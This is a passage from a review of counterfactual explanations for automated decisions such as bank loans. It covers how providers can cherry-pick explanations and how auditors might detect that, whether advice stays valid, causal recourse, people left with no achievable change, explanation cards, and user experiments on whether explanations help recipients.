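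Such advice also makes the refusal look like her responsibility. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare this to a fire that spreads through a block of flats because the developer broke regulations by using flammable materials. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had lined the walls with several fountains instead of furniture and books. The tenants could follow this advice in their next flat, but nobody would accept it as the explanation of the fire.

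Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose that every decision should come with an explanation that aims at understanding, meaning one that gives the main reasons for the decision. The provider could add practical advice, but should call it a recommendation. One might object that if several counterfactuals are true, none of them is *the* reason. They reply that true reasons can differ in importance. The moon's gravity has some effect on a falling apple, but somebody who knew only about the moon would not understand why apples fall.

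Importance is hard to measure. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh suggest approaches such as looking for features that matter consistently across many people's decisions, but they do not offer a finished method, and they accept that counterfactual explanations may be the wrong tool. Until there is an agreed method, a provider could search for a definition of "main reason" that suits it, much as it can now search for a counterfactual that suits it.

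A deeper objection is that the main reason for a decision may not be the one that gives the recipient grounds for complaint. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh list grounds for contestation as a separate aim of explanations and concentrate on the other two. They expect an explanation of the main reasons to reveal bias if bias is among those reasons. But a small bias can decide a close case. The applicant in the earlier example scored 96 when the pass mark was 100, and had lost 40 points for a past bankruptcy. Suppose that 5 of the other points she lost were for being a woman. The bankruptcy is still the main reason, with eight times the effect, but a man with the same record would have scored 101 and got the loan.

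An explanation of the main reason would tell her about the bankruptcy and give her no reason to suspect anything else. An ordinary search for the smallest change might have helped her more, because it could have found the 5 points. For the 65-year-old, either approach would have revealed the role of age, and only the preference for practical advice hid it. A provider that wanted to support complaints would have to mention any protected attribute that changed the outcome, however little weight it had.

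### A definition of cherry-picking

An auditor, meaning an outside party that checks a model or its explanations, needs a clearer test than whether the provider's choice looks convenient. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, provide one. They start from the explanation specification, the full recipe for producing an explanation. It consists of a set of models F, a set of search methods M and a rule for ranking the results. For a person with data x, the recipe yields these candidates:

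E(x) = {m(f, x) : f ∈ F, m ∈ M}

E(x) contains every explanation that some method in the recipe produces for some model in the recipe. If a program makes random choices, each seed (the number that fixes those choices) counts as a separate method, so that each method always gives the same answer. The ranking rule orders these explanations, and a tie-breaking rule ensures that exactly one comes first. A provider cherry-picks if it discloses an explanation e with rank(e) > 1, meaning any explanation other than the first.

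Hinns and colleagues give the example of a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job and has been refused a loan. The bank's method produces five candidate explanations, each describing changes that would have reversed the decision.

| | Income | Gender | Contract | Age | Features changed | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | €25,000 | F | Temporary | 30 | – | – |
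| e1 | €28,000 | M | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| e2 | €30,000 | F | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| e3 | €26,000 | F | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| e4 | €35,000 | M | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| e5 | €30,000 | M | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

The bank's real rule is to prefer the explanation that changes the fewest features and to break ties by choosing the lower-numbered one. This rule selects e1, which changes her income and her gender. The bank doesn't want to mention gender, so it has to use e2 or e3, and either choice is cherry-picking.

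If an auditor asks how it chose, the bank can hide this by naming a different rule. Suppose it sends the applicant e3 and says that it always picks the candidate at the smallest scaled distance. To calculate this distance, the bank rescales income and age so that the values in the table run from 0 to 1, and counts a change of gender or contract as 1. It then squares the changes, adds them up and takes the square root:

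e1: √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044

e3: √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025

Now e3 ranks first, and the bank appears to have followed its rule. Distance is a standard way of ranking counterfactuals, so the auditor has no obvious reason to object. But the bank has not disclosed that it picked the rule after seeing the candidates. Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance".

e3 wins by so little that other reasonable choices would change the result. If the bank added up the changes without squaring them, as Wachter and colleagues recommended, e1 and e3 would tie at 1.3, and the tie-breaking rule would decide whether the applicant heard about gender. The result also depends on which other candidates the search found. Without e2 and e5, the oldest person in the table would be 32 instead of 35. The one-year change in e3 would then count as 0.5 instead of 0.2, its distance would rise to 1.12, and e1 would win.

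The definition assumes that the recipe is sound and that the provider set it without regard to the result. A bank whose real rule had always been "never mention gender" would pass the ranking test every time, so the auditor would have to object to the rule itself. Hinns and colleagues give no general criteria for a sound recipe, because soundness depends on the field.

### What an auditor can detect

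An auditor with full access to the provider's code, models, seeds and ranking rule can generate all the candidate explanations herself and check whether the disclosed one ranks first. Without that access, she sees only the procedure that the provider states.

Hinns and colleagues tested this on the Adult data with a random forest and a version of DiCE that searches at random. They used ten seeds to generate ten candidate explanations for each person. The provider secretly avoided any explanation that changed sex, marital status or relationship (a person's place in the family, such as wife or own child). When the provider claimed to choose the explanation closest to the person's real data, the auditor caught it within ten cases because she could produce closer explanations than some of those it gave.

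The provider then claimed to choose by the number of changed features, and the auditor found no discrepancy in the same ten cases. Explanations rarely tie on distance, but many change two or three features, so the provider could often find a harmless explanation that scored as well as the best one. The auditor found discrepancies only when she checked 100 cases, 8 of which had a better explanation than the one disclosed.

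If 8% of a provider's explanations fail the check, an auditor would need to sample 36 cases at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. A random sample of ten has about a 43% chance of containing none. The auditor would need a larger sample if the provider were more careful or its ranking rule produced more ties.

An auditor can confirm that the stated settings produce the disclosed explanations, but not that the provider tried no other settings. The provider might have run the program with a thousand seeds and reported only the ten that gave convenient explanations.

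Often she will have less information. The provider may share its code but not its seeds, or keep the model private and only let her send it queries. She can't then rely on quality to detect cherry-picked explanations, because they are not always worse than honest ones. Hinns and colleagues ran DiCE with 50 different seeds for the model and 50 for the search. They ran each version twice, once allowing all features to change and once holding the sensitive ones fixed, and averaged the results over the same 500 people. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so its cherry-picked explanations were better by this measure.

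This is because this version of DiCE replaces one randomly chosen feature with a value from somebody else's data, then tries two features, then three, and stops as soon as the decision flips. Holding some features fixed can reduce the number of useless attempts. Distance and plausibility scores were equally unreliable warning signs, since changing the random seeds could shift them as much as holding the sensitive features fixed did.

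The experiment used one dataset and a program that depends heavily on chance. A more systematic search method would vary less from run to run, but the provider could still switch between methods. Hinns and colleagues found larger differences between the versions of DiCE than between runs of its random version.

Recipients who pool their letters, or journalists who collect them, have only the explanations. Hinns and colleagues prove that cherry-picking is then undetectable unless something limits the models, methods and ranking rules that the provider might have used. Without such limits, any explanation could have come from some combination of model and method, so nobody can work out which candidates the provider had or which should have ranked first. Investigators could prove cherry-picking by pointing to one better candidate, but they can't tell whether a better-looking explanation was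 ever available to the provider.

They can do a little more if the provider has committed to a simple kind of model. Suppose a bank says that it uses a linear scorecard, which adds or subtracts points for each feature separately. In such a scorecard, extra income either helps everybody or hurts everybody. If the bank tells women that they needed an income above €50,000 and men that they needed one below it, it must have misdescribed its system, though the contradiction would not show which explanations it had held back. Even this check is unlikely to work with a large neural network, which can produce almost any pattern.

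### Fixing the recipe in advance

Because so little can be detected afterwards, Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting the provider's freedom beforehand. The provider should record the model, the search method and its settings, the ranking rule and all the seeds. It should also record the tie-breaking rule, because in their experiment the provider's undetected choices were mostly among tied explanations. If the search stops at a limit, the provider should state the limit as a number of steps rather than a length of time, because a faster computer completes more steps in a minute. Where a method has to be random, the provider should take the seeds from a list fixed in advance or combine the results of many seeds.

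Sullivan and Kasirzadeh borrow a similar remedy from the social sciences, where researchers guard against p-hacking by registering their analysis before they see the data. They want designers of explanation methods to register their assumptions in the same way and keep to them, even when a recipient would have preferred a different explanation. Brughmans and colleagues propose that providers submit the reasons for their choices to a third party. They also considered showing recipients every explanation, but feared this would overwhelm people and reveal too much about the model.

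Suppose the bank in the loan example had deposited its recipe with an outside body before the woman applied. The recipe would choose the explanation with the fewest changed features, break ties in favor of the lower number, and use a fixed list of seeds. An auditor could rerun it on her data, get e1, and see that the bank had sent e3. That one case would be enough to show that the bank had not followed its recipe, and the bank could not defend itself by saying afterward that it had chosen by distance.

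A provider could still get around this by testing many recipes on past applicants and registering one that hardly ever mentions gender. Hinns and colleagues therefore want regulators to agree on shared recipes for fields such as banking, so that providers do not write their own. But if a shared recipe allowed only changes that customers can make, every bank that followed it would leave gender out of its letters.

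## Checking that the advice holds for someone who follows it

A provider that follows a procedure fixed in advance can still give advice that fails. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a 32-year-old applicant who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and advises her to raise her balance to $14,000. She estimates that on $55,000 a year she could save $5,000 annually, so she plans to reapply in two years.

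The bank's explanation is true if its model accepts a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $14,000. But the woman will be 34 and earn $55,000 when she reapplies, and the bank may never have checked whether its model would accept her then.

### What the applicant assumes

Günther and colleagues find three assumptions in plans like hers and define each formally. In the notation used earlier, x is her data, x′ is the altered data in the explanation, and f gives the score. The pass mark is t.

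She assumes that saving more than $14,000 can't hurt. For a feature j, such as her balance, this holds if

f(x′ + λeⱼ) ≥ t for every λ ≥ 0

where λeⱼ adds the amount λ to feature j and leaves the other features alone. This property is called monotonicity. Suppose that the model accepts balances from $13,000 to $20,000 but rejects those from $20,000 to $24,000, because the few past customers in that range happened to default. If she saves hard and reaches $21,000, the bank will refuse her again, although its letter was true. In a random forest that Günther and colleagues trained to predict incomes, working even more hours than the explanation recommended undid the favourable prediction.

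She also assumes that the advice will survive changes in her other features, such as two more birthdays. An explanation is stable in this sense if every feature has a lower limit l and an upper limit u, with l < x′ < u, such that

f(z) ≥ t for every z between l and u

The limits form a box around x′, and the model accepts everyone inside it. If the model requires $18,000 from anyone over 33, the box ends at age 33, and she will be outside it by the time she reapplies.

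Finally, she may assume that similar people would get similar advice. This requires a box around her present data x, such that

f(z) < t ≤ f(z + (x′ − x)) for every z in the box

The model now rejects everyone in this box but would accept them if they made the same change she did. Suppose a colleague who earns $49,000 copies her plan and saves $10,000. If the model has a much higher savings requirement for people who earn less than $50,000, the plan will fail for him.

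The usual search for the smallest change works against stability. Its result lies on the decision boundary, where a slightly lower balance means a refusal, so no box fits around it. If the cut-off is $14,000, the bank would have to recommend perhaps $14,500 to give her a margin. Its explanation would then score slightly worse on proximity.

Günther and colleagues proved that an explanation with neither kind of stability reveals nothing reliable about how the model treats other data, even if monotonicity holds. An explanation with either kind reveals something, but possibly very little, because a box one dollar wide would satisfy the definition. The applicant needs a box large enough to include her data as it will be in two years.

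### From features to actions

Advice to earn €3,000 more is less clear than advice to save $10,000, because the recipient could look for a better-paid job, wait for a raise or work longer hours. Barocas and colleagues point out that these routes can lead to different decisions. If the model also uses length of employment, a new job raises her income but resets her time with her employer to zero, and the bank may refuse her again. If she waits for a raise, she also gains time in the job and may need less than €3,000.

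She would not learn this from her letter. A sparse explanation lists the features she should change and leaves out those she must keep as they are, so she may not know that length of employment counts.

Barocas and colleagues list four assumptions that providers easily overlook. One is that each change in a feature corresponds to a clear action, which implies that other features stay the same when the recipient acts. Another is that changes in different features can be compared using the spread of the data. Providers also ignore how following the advice would affect the rest of the recipient's life. For example, someone who wants to move to a job with better health insurance would be unwise to stay in her current job just to lengthen her employment record.

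The fourth assumption is that the model will not change, is monotonic and has only two outcomes. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so an applicant trying to build up time in a job could wait too long before applying. They also describe a careful borrower who will accept only a low interest rate. An explanation might tell her how to qualify for an expensive loan, and she might conclude that no cheaper one was available.

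A bank could tailor its advice to an applicant by asking about her health, family and plans. But she would have to give private information to a company that, unlike a lawyer, has no duty to act in her interest.

### Advice based on causes

In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) challenge the assumption that features are independent. They propose searching for the action that requires the least effort, and working out everything each action would change before checking whether the model would accept the result.

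In their example, an applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The model approves a loan if salary plus five times the balance comes to at least $225,000, and she has $200,000. An ordinary counterfactual explanation would tell her to earn $25,000 more or save $5,000 more. But suppose that people like her save 30% of their salary. A raise of $10,000 would then also add $3,000 to her balance:

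$85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000

So a raise of $10,000 is enough, and the advice to earn $25,000 more asked for two and a half times what she needed.

To calculate the new balance, the method needs an equation for how each feature depends on its causes. A feature that she acts on takes its new value directly. For any other feature i, the method uses

new xᵢ = old xᵢ + gᵢ(new causes) − gᵢ(old causes)

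where gᵢ is the equation for that feature. Here g is 0.3 times salary, so the new balance is $25,000 + $25,500 − $22,500 = $28,000. Whatever else makes her a better or worse saver than average stays in the old balance and carries over.

Side effects can also work against the recipient. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a lender that requires income to exceed spending by a fixed margin. Suppose the margin is €1,000 a month and an applicant has only €500 to spare. Earning €500 more would be enough if her spending stayed the same, but people who earn more tend to spend more. If she spends a share α of any extra income, she needs a raise of €500 / (1 − α), which is €1,250 when α is 0.6. If she spends all of the extra income, no raise is enough.

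Karimi and colleagues proved that an ordinary counterfactual explanation is generally guaranteed to work only if the features a person changes have no effect on the other features. They also tested their causal method on German credit data. For one 32-year-old man, the ordinary method recommended waiting six years. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. Across 50 people refused credit, following the ordinary advice took on average 39% more effort than following the causal advice with a logistic regression model, and 65% more with a decision tree.

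These savings depend on the equations being right, and Karimi and colleagues estimated those equations from the same kind of data with simple linear regressions. They also measured the difficulty of each change relative to the feature's range in the data, so their method corrects the assumption of independence but still assumes that the difficulty of different changes is comparable.

This approach requires a provider to know which features affect which, by how much, and that no unrecorded factor influences several of them at once. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely know the true causal model. They reply that ordinary explanations also rest on a causal assumption, usually unstated, that every feature is independent of the others. Their reply is fair, but it shows only that both kinds of advice need checking.

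Plečko and colleagues point out that advice can fail even when the causal model is correct, because earlier causal methods assume that a person's unrecorded circumstances will be the same at the second attempt. A student who fails an exam and is told to attend office hours before retaking it may sleep worse or feel more stressed the second time, although her ability will probably be the same. To estimate how much such circumstances change between attempts, they use records of the same people before and after they acted. A bank could collect such records from customers who reapply.

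### Advice that expires

The applicant with $4,000 needs two years to follow her advice, and lenders routinely retrain their models, so she could do everything the bank recommended and still be refused. A new model may set different requirements because a recession, for example, has changed who repays. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) shows that advice may also stop working because people follow it.

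Researchers have designed "robust" explanations to prevent this. The program looks for a change that would lead to the desired decision under every model in a set of plausible successors to the current one. Choosing that set is difficult. It can be mathematically convenient to include all models whose internal weights differ from the current ones by no more than a small amount, but retraining on new data may change the weights by more than that.

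*Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) tested six robust methods and two standard ones under eight kinds of model change, using four datasets and five neural networks for each. It found that guarantees for small changes in the weights are a poor guide to whether advice still holds after retraining. It also warns against judging a method by its robustness score alone, because a method can look reliable by giving advice to fewer people or by recommending larger changes.

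Most of this research considers a single update, but a bank may update its model many times. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) notes that repeated updates can make an explanation outdated even if it was robust when the bank issued it. The paper proposes repairing existing explanations as the model changes. A corrected target would help someone who has not started saving, but it may be unwelcome to an applicant 18 months into a two-year plan.

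A legal remedy would remove the need to predict the next model. As Barocas and colleagues report, Wachter and colleagues argued that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model has changed. This puts the risk of a model change on the bank, which controls the retraining. The bank could object that it would have to lend to people who, on newer evidence, are likely to default. An expiry date on the promise would limit the bank's risk and at least tell the applicant how long she has to make the changes.

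### People with no achievable change

Some people can't get a better decision from a model no matter what they do. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example with two yes-or-no features. One is whether the applicant has applied before, and the other is whether she is at least 60. Both can change from no to yes but never back. Of 42 people for whom both answers are yes, 27 failed to repay and 15 repaid. The most accurate model refuses all 42, including the 15 who would have repaid, and none of them can change that decision.

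To find such people in real data, Kothari and colleagues construct a reachable set for each person:

R(x) = {x + a : a ∈ A(x)}

A(x) contains every combination of changes that is possible for someone with data x. For example, it excludes any decrease in age, and any increase in years of account history without an equal increase in age. The program then runs the model on every point in R(x). If the model rejects them all, the person has no recourse. Kothari and colleagues applied this test to three credit datasets and three kinds of model, and found that the following shares of refused people had no recourse.

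| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans (HELOC) | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| GiveMeCredit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

These figures are minimums, since the test used only limits that apply to everybody and left out individual ones, such as whether a particular applicant could find a better job. The number of people without recourse also depends heavily on the choice of model. On the home equity data, XGBoost and the random forest (both built from many decision trees) were about equally accurate, so a lender could have left fewer people without recourse by choosing XGBoost, with almost no loss of accuracy. On GiveMeCredit, however, the random forest left far fewer people without recourse, so a lender has to run the test on its own models.

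Ordinary explanation programs can hide the fact that some people have no recourse, because they can give advice that is impossible to follow. DiCE produced advice for 57.3% of the applicants whom XGBoost refused on the home equity data. The advice was impossible to follow for 42.1% of all those refused, so only about 15% received advice that they could have carried out, although nearly 78% had some way to be accepted. DiCE could enforce limits on single features but not limits that link several. When Kothari and colleagues used another program to check only simple limits, recourse seemed to exist for about 99% of the people refused by logistic regression, although 22.2% had none.

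Their method works only for features with separate values, such as whole years, because it has to list every reachable point. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) samples reachable points at random instead, so it can handle any dataset and uncertain side effects, and it only needs to query the model. However, its answer is probabilistic. If the model rejects 300 randomly chosen reachable points, the bank can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such points would succeed, though the applicant needs only one that does.

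Tests on individuals also miss people who have not applied yet. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches for whole groups without recourse, described by ranges such as age and income bands. The method needs no personal data and takes seconds on real datasets, so a developer could use it before releasing a model. However, it covers only linear models and others that can be written in that form. The paper cites a UK liver allocation model that prevented young patients from receiving a transplant, however ill they were.

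A bank can also train its model so that more refused applicants could be accepted by making a limited change. *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) lets the bank choose what share of refused applicants should have this option. In simulated deployments, it guaranteed the option for 70% of refused people in 11 of 12 settings, compared with 2 for RABIT, an earlier method. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability, provided that future applicants resemble the sample used to check it. A change counts as limited if it shifts the applicant's rank among other people by no more than a set amount, but this shift may bear little relation to the effort involved.

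### What an explanation card states

Günther and colleagues want providers to state where their advice holds. Their explanation card adds this information to an ordinary counterfactual explanation. In the main example, a decision tree trained on German credit data refuses an applicant because she has no savings, and the card advises her to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks.

According to the card, the advice remains valid as long as her savings are above 100 DM and she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and any other credits make no difference, but a change in her job or number of dependents might lead to another refusal. The card also states that the same refusal and advice apply to similar applicants who are younger than 26.5, have no checking account and have less than 100 DM in savings.

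The warning about the checking account could be valuable, because someone who visits a bank to open a savings account might well open a checking account too. A second card, for a model that predicts income, contains advice for someone with a bachelor's degree to get a master's and work 32 hours a week instead of 25. It also includes a warning that the advice holds only if they don't study beyond a master's, and few people would guess that a doctorate might lose them the favourable prediction.

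The German card is less clear about age. The limit of 26.5 appears only in the sentence about similar applicants, so a 26-year-old would have to work out that the guarantee may end on her next birthday. The card also omits what will happen if the bank retrains its model. Günther and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether cards prevent misunderstandings.

### What certification costs

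For a single decision tree, the boxes on the card take little computation. A tree sorts people by a series of questions such as "Are savings above 100 DM?", and everyone with the same answers reaches the same leaf and gets the same decision. The answers that lead to the accepting leaf set the limits of the box around x′. To find the box around the applicant's present data, the program shifts the accepting box back by the recommended change and keeps the part that overlaps with her own leaf. Text templates can turn the limits into sentences.

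Larger models are more difficult. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews the computing time involved. Finding the smallest sufficient change is computationally hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, for combinations of models, such as random forests, and for most single models other than decision trees and monotonic ones. Proving that no small enough change exists is hard in the same sense.

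Hossain and colleagues get around this by accepting incomplete answers. Their program goes through the trees in a combined model one at a time. In each tree, it picks a region that the applicant can feasibly reach and notes the lowest score she could get there. If these lowest scores add up to more than the pass mark, the model accepts every point she can feasibly reach in the box where the regions overlap. This takes milliseconds per person and could supply part of an explanation card for a model with many trees.

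If the scores fall short, however, the applicant may still have recourse, and an ordinary search found far more workable changes than this program did. The program also assumes that each feature can change separately. In the tests by Kothari and colleagues, the program detected most people's lack of recourse only when it took account of links between features, so a bank would also have to check those links before relying on a certificate.

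A card also has a commercial drawback for providers, because each limit it states reveals a little more of the model. Barocas and colleagues expect providers to resist explanations that would eventually disclose the whole model.

### What a provider can test before sending the letter

Before writing to the applicant with $4,000, the bank could run its model on a 34-year-old with an income of $55,000 a year and $14,000 in savings. This takes one query and would catch the most obvious failure of her plan. Other failures take more work to catch, and some depend on facts the bank doesn't have.

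| Possible failure | Test before sending | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeding the target leads to a refusal | Raise each recommended feature beyond its target and rerun the model | Values outside the tested range |
| Other features change while she acts | Run the model on the data she is likely to have when she reapplies | Changes that nobody expects, such as losing her job |
| The advice is impossible | Check the altered data against limits on single features and links between features | Limits that apply only to her |
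| No achievable change exists | List or sample her reachable set | A sample may miss a rare route |
| Her action has side effects | Calculate them with a causal model and compare the results with records of people who reapplied | Whether the causal model fits her |
| The bank retrains its model | Try the advice on models trained with different or newer data | Future economic conditions and lending policy |

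If the bank finds that an applicant has no recourse, it should tell her so instead of suggesting a change she can't make. She could then spend her time contesting the decision or applying elsewhere.

The bank can also measure how long its advice stays valid. It could take the letters it sent two years ago, apply the recommended changes to each applicant's original data, and count how many applicants the current model would approve. If a third of the recommendations no longer work, new applicants should know that before they start saving.

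## Testing whether explanations help the people who receive them

A bank can run all of these checks without learning what applicants do with its letters. Finding that out takes experiments with people, which developers of explanation methods rarely run. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) cite a survey of more than 100 counterfactual methods, only 21% of which had been tested on users. Their own study tests the field's assumption that counterfactual explanations are the best kind to give people seeking recourse.

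### Advising a rejected applicant

Upadhyay and colleagues asked online participants to act as careers advisers at a college. Each student had applied unsuccessfully for a paid internship and wanted to reapply. Participants saw the student's CV, which rated four skills from zero to five stars, and feedback from the hiring manager. They then chose up to four courses from a timetable covering three semesters. Each course added one star to a skill.

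Some feedback was a counterfactual explanation, which gave an example of star ratings that would have won the internship. The rest was a list of the three most important skills in order, without numbers. Lenders already use versions of these lists, which are known as reason codes.

The students were short of money and might lose their homes if they had to wait too long. The model that assessed the applications did not take their circumstances or the timetable into account. Participants earned a bonus only if the new application succeeded, and the bonus was five times as large for a two-semester plan as for a three-semester plan.

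Seven combinations of courses would work for each student. In half of the tasks the timetable fitted the advice, and a student could complete any of the seven combinations within two semesters. In the other half the timetable clashed with the advice, so following the counterfactual took three semesters, although one other combination took only two. The clash also affected the reason codes, because the college did not teach the most important skill in the first semester.

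Experiment 1 had 100 participants after exclusions, and each used both kinds of feedback. Acceptance rates were almost the same, 78.5% with counterfactuals and 77.2% with reason codes, although the researchers had expected counterfactuals to produce more acceptances. Successful plans averaged 2.00 semesters with counterfactuals and 2.08 with reason codes when the timetable fitted, but 2.90 with counterfactuals and 2.47 with reason codes when it clashed. The effect size was 0.38 for the advantage of counterfactuals when the timetable fitted and 0.61 for their disadvantage when it clashed, on a scale the researchers used where 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large.

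Every successful plan took either two or three semesters, so these averages show how often people found a two-semester plan. When the timetable clashed, about 10% of their successful plans took two semesters with counterfactuals, compared with 53% with reason codes.

Participants' comments suggest a reason. Most people with a counterfactual chose the courses it implied. People with reason codes mentioned time more often, and if the top skill came too late in the timetable, many of them moved on to the second. People with a counterfactual couldn't tell from it whether an extra star in one skill would make up for a missing star in another.

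Even so, 74% of participants preferred the counterfactuals. They liked having exact numbers and thought these made the choice easier. Before answering, they learned how many of their applications had succeeded in total, but the total did not show which kind of feedback had helped them more.

In two further experiments, the researchers tested whether an alternative would work better than reason codes. The table lists the result for the alternative first, then the result for reason codes.

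| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative to reason codes | One counterfactual | Bars showing each skill's importance | Two counterfactuals |
| Participants analysed | 100 | 100 | 102 |
| Applications accepted | 78.5% / 77.2% | 81.0% / 79.2% | 88.1% / 72.3% |
| Semesters, timetable fits | 2.00 / 2.08 | 2.09 / 2.06 | 2.00 / 2.01 |
| Semesters, timetable fits one of the two counterfactuals | – | – | 2.13 / 2.34 |
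| Semesters, timetable clashes | 2.90 / 2.47 | 2.62 / 2.52 | 2.95 / 2.36 |
| Share preferring the alternative | 74% | 76% | 75% |

Unlike a ranked list, the bars in Experiment 2 showed how much more one skill counted than another. They did not raise acceptance significantly, and they made plans slightly slower when the timetable clashed. Some participants seem to have put too much weight on a skill with a long bar.

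Showing participants two counterfactuals raised acceptance by almost 16 percentage points compared with reason codes, a large effect (0.51). It also led to quicker plans when one of the two fitted the timetable. When neither fitted, participants did worse than in any other condition, and some wrote that they had no choice but to follow one of them. They apparently mistook the two examples for a complete list. A provider could add a sentence saying that other routes exist, but the study did not test this.

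Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were not facing rejection themselves, that the data were artificial, and that the model was simple. They argue that the failure of counterfactuals still matters because real life contains many more circumstances unknown to a model. Their argument is reasonable, but they built the clash into the timetable, so the experiment shows that such failures can happen but doesn't measure how common they are.

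The simple model may also have made the reason codes seem more helpful than they would otherwise be. It gave each skill a fixed weight, so one ranking was correct for every student. In a more complex model, the most important feature can differ between people and change as a person improves, so a ranked list would be a less reliable guide. A real applicant would also know her own circumstances better than any adviser and might be more willing to depart from bad advice, but she would not get practice rounds in which to learn whether her plan had worked.

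### Experiments that found benefits

Counterfactual explanations have done better in other tasks. Upadhyay and colleagues report that in an experiment by Celar and Byrne, people made more accurate decisions of their own after counterfactual explanations than after causal ones. In another, by Lee and Chew, clinicians and laypeople assessed a physical condition with an AI system's help. They accepted its wrong assessments less often when it gave counterfactuals than when it showed which features had mattered. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, people predicted a system's decisions better with counterfactuals than with no explanation, but no better than with causal explanations.

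*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), a study of 236 people, reports benefits from counterfactuals that give an interval instead of a single value. Nearly all the participants had a university degree, so they were probably better prepared for such explanations than many people who are refused loans.

These benefits concern understanding a system or using its output to make a decision. A refused applicant has a different task, because someone else has already made the decision and she has to work out what to do given her own circumstances. Counterfactuals can therefore improve understanding in one experiment and slow people down in another.

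### False beliefs about causes

People who receive an explanation may mistake a statement about the model for a fact about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested this in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* by asking people to advise a friend called Tom who wanted a higher salary. The questions covered nine factors. Some could plausibly raise pay, such as an advanced degree, some looked irrelevant, such as an office plant, and others were more likely to result from high pay, such as renting a penthouse.

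The first experiment had 93 participants in three groups. One group heard nothing about AI. The second learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. The third also received a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how well each factor predicted salary and how strongly they would recommend that Tom adopt it in the hope of earning more.

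People who saw the explanations were readier to recommend the changes than people in either of the other groups. But they did not think the factors predicted salary any better than people who saw only the prediction did. So the explanations seem to have led people to infer that the factors affect salary, as Tešić and Hahn had expected. The effect on recommendations was fairly small (η² = 0.03, so group accounted for about 3% of the variation in answers). It appeared for the doubtful factors but not for education and the choice between public and private sector, which people already recommended strongly.

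The second experiment, with 271 people, found the same result and tested a warning. Half of the participants read that a factor correlated with higher pay does not necessarily cause it. Among them, those who knew about the AI system also read that such systems learn correlations, and those who had explanations read that the explanations described these correlations. The warning made people who had explanations less ready to recommend the changes, to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction. It may not have restored their original beliefs, because in this experiment the prediction alone had already made people somewhat readier to recommend the changes.

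A loan applicant faces a slightly different danger from Tom. If the bank's model rewards a feature, changing it may win her the loan whether or not it makes her better able to repay. She could then take on debt believing she had become a safer borrower. A warning for her would have to cover two points, that the change should alter the model's decision and that it may not alter her finances. The warning in the experiment covered only the second, which on its own might put her off a change that would have got her the loan.

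### Feeling that a decision is fair and noticing that it is not

*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reviews earlier findings that people tend to regard both human and automated decisions as fairer when they receive clear, individual reasons. So it matters greatly whether explanations also help people notice unfair decisions. The main experiments on this are indirect evidence about how counterfactuals affect recipients, because they used explanations that show which features or words mattered, and their participants made decisions with a model's help rather than receiving them.

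In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) had 600 people read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. An AI system recommended an answer for each biography. It was right in eight cases and wrong in six, and its mistakes followed gender stereotypes. It labelled women professors as teachers and men teachers as professors. One group of participants saw no explanations, a second saw job-related words highlighted, such as "research", and a third saw gender-related words highlighted, such as "she" or "husband". The two sets of highlights came from different models, but the models' recommendations matched on every biography.

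On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the system's fairness at 3.53 when the highlighted words concerned the job and 2.54 when they concerned gender, even though the recommendations were identical. The gap is slightly more than one standard deviation, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with the job-related words and 58.0% with the gendered words, and these differences could be due to chance.

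People who thought the system least fair rejected 52% of its recommendations, while those who thought it fairest rejected 31%. But the less fair people thought the system was, the more they rejected correct and incorrect recommendations alike, and they became no better at telling the two apart. Without explanations, people mistook professors for teachers at a rate 19.3 percentage points higher for women than for men. The gendered highlights cut this gap to 9.7 points because people mistook fewer women and more men for teachers. With the job-related highlights, the gap grew.

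Schoeffer and colleagues did not ask the group without explanations about fairness, so their experiment can't show whether a system seems fairer with an explanation than without one. It does show that perceived fairness depends heavily on which explanation people see. If counterfactuals work the same way, a bank that leaves sex out of the explanations in its letters would make its decisions look considerably fairer without changing them.

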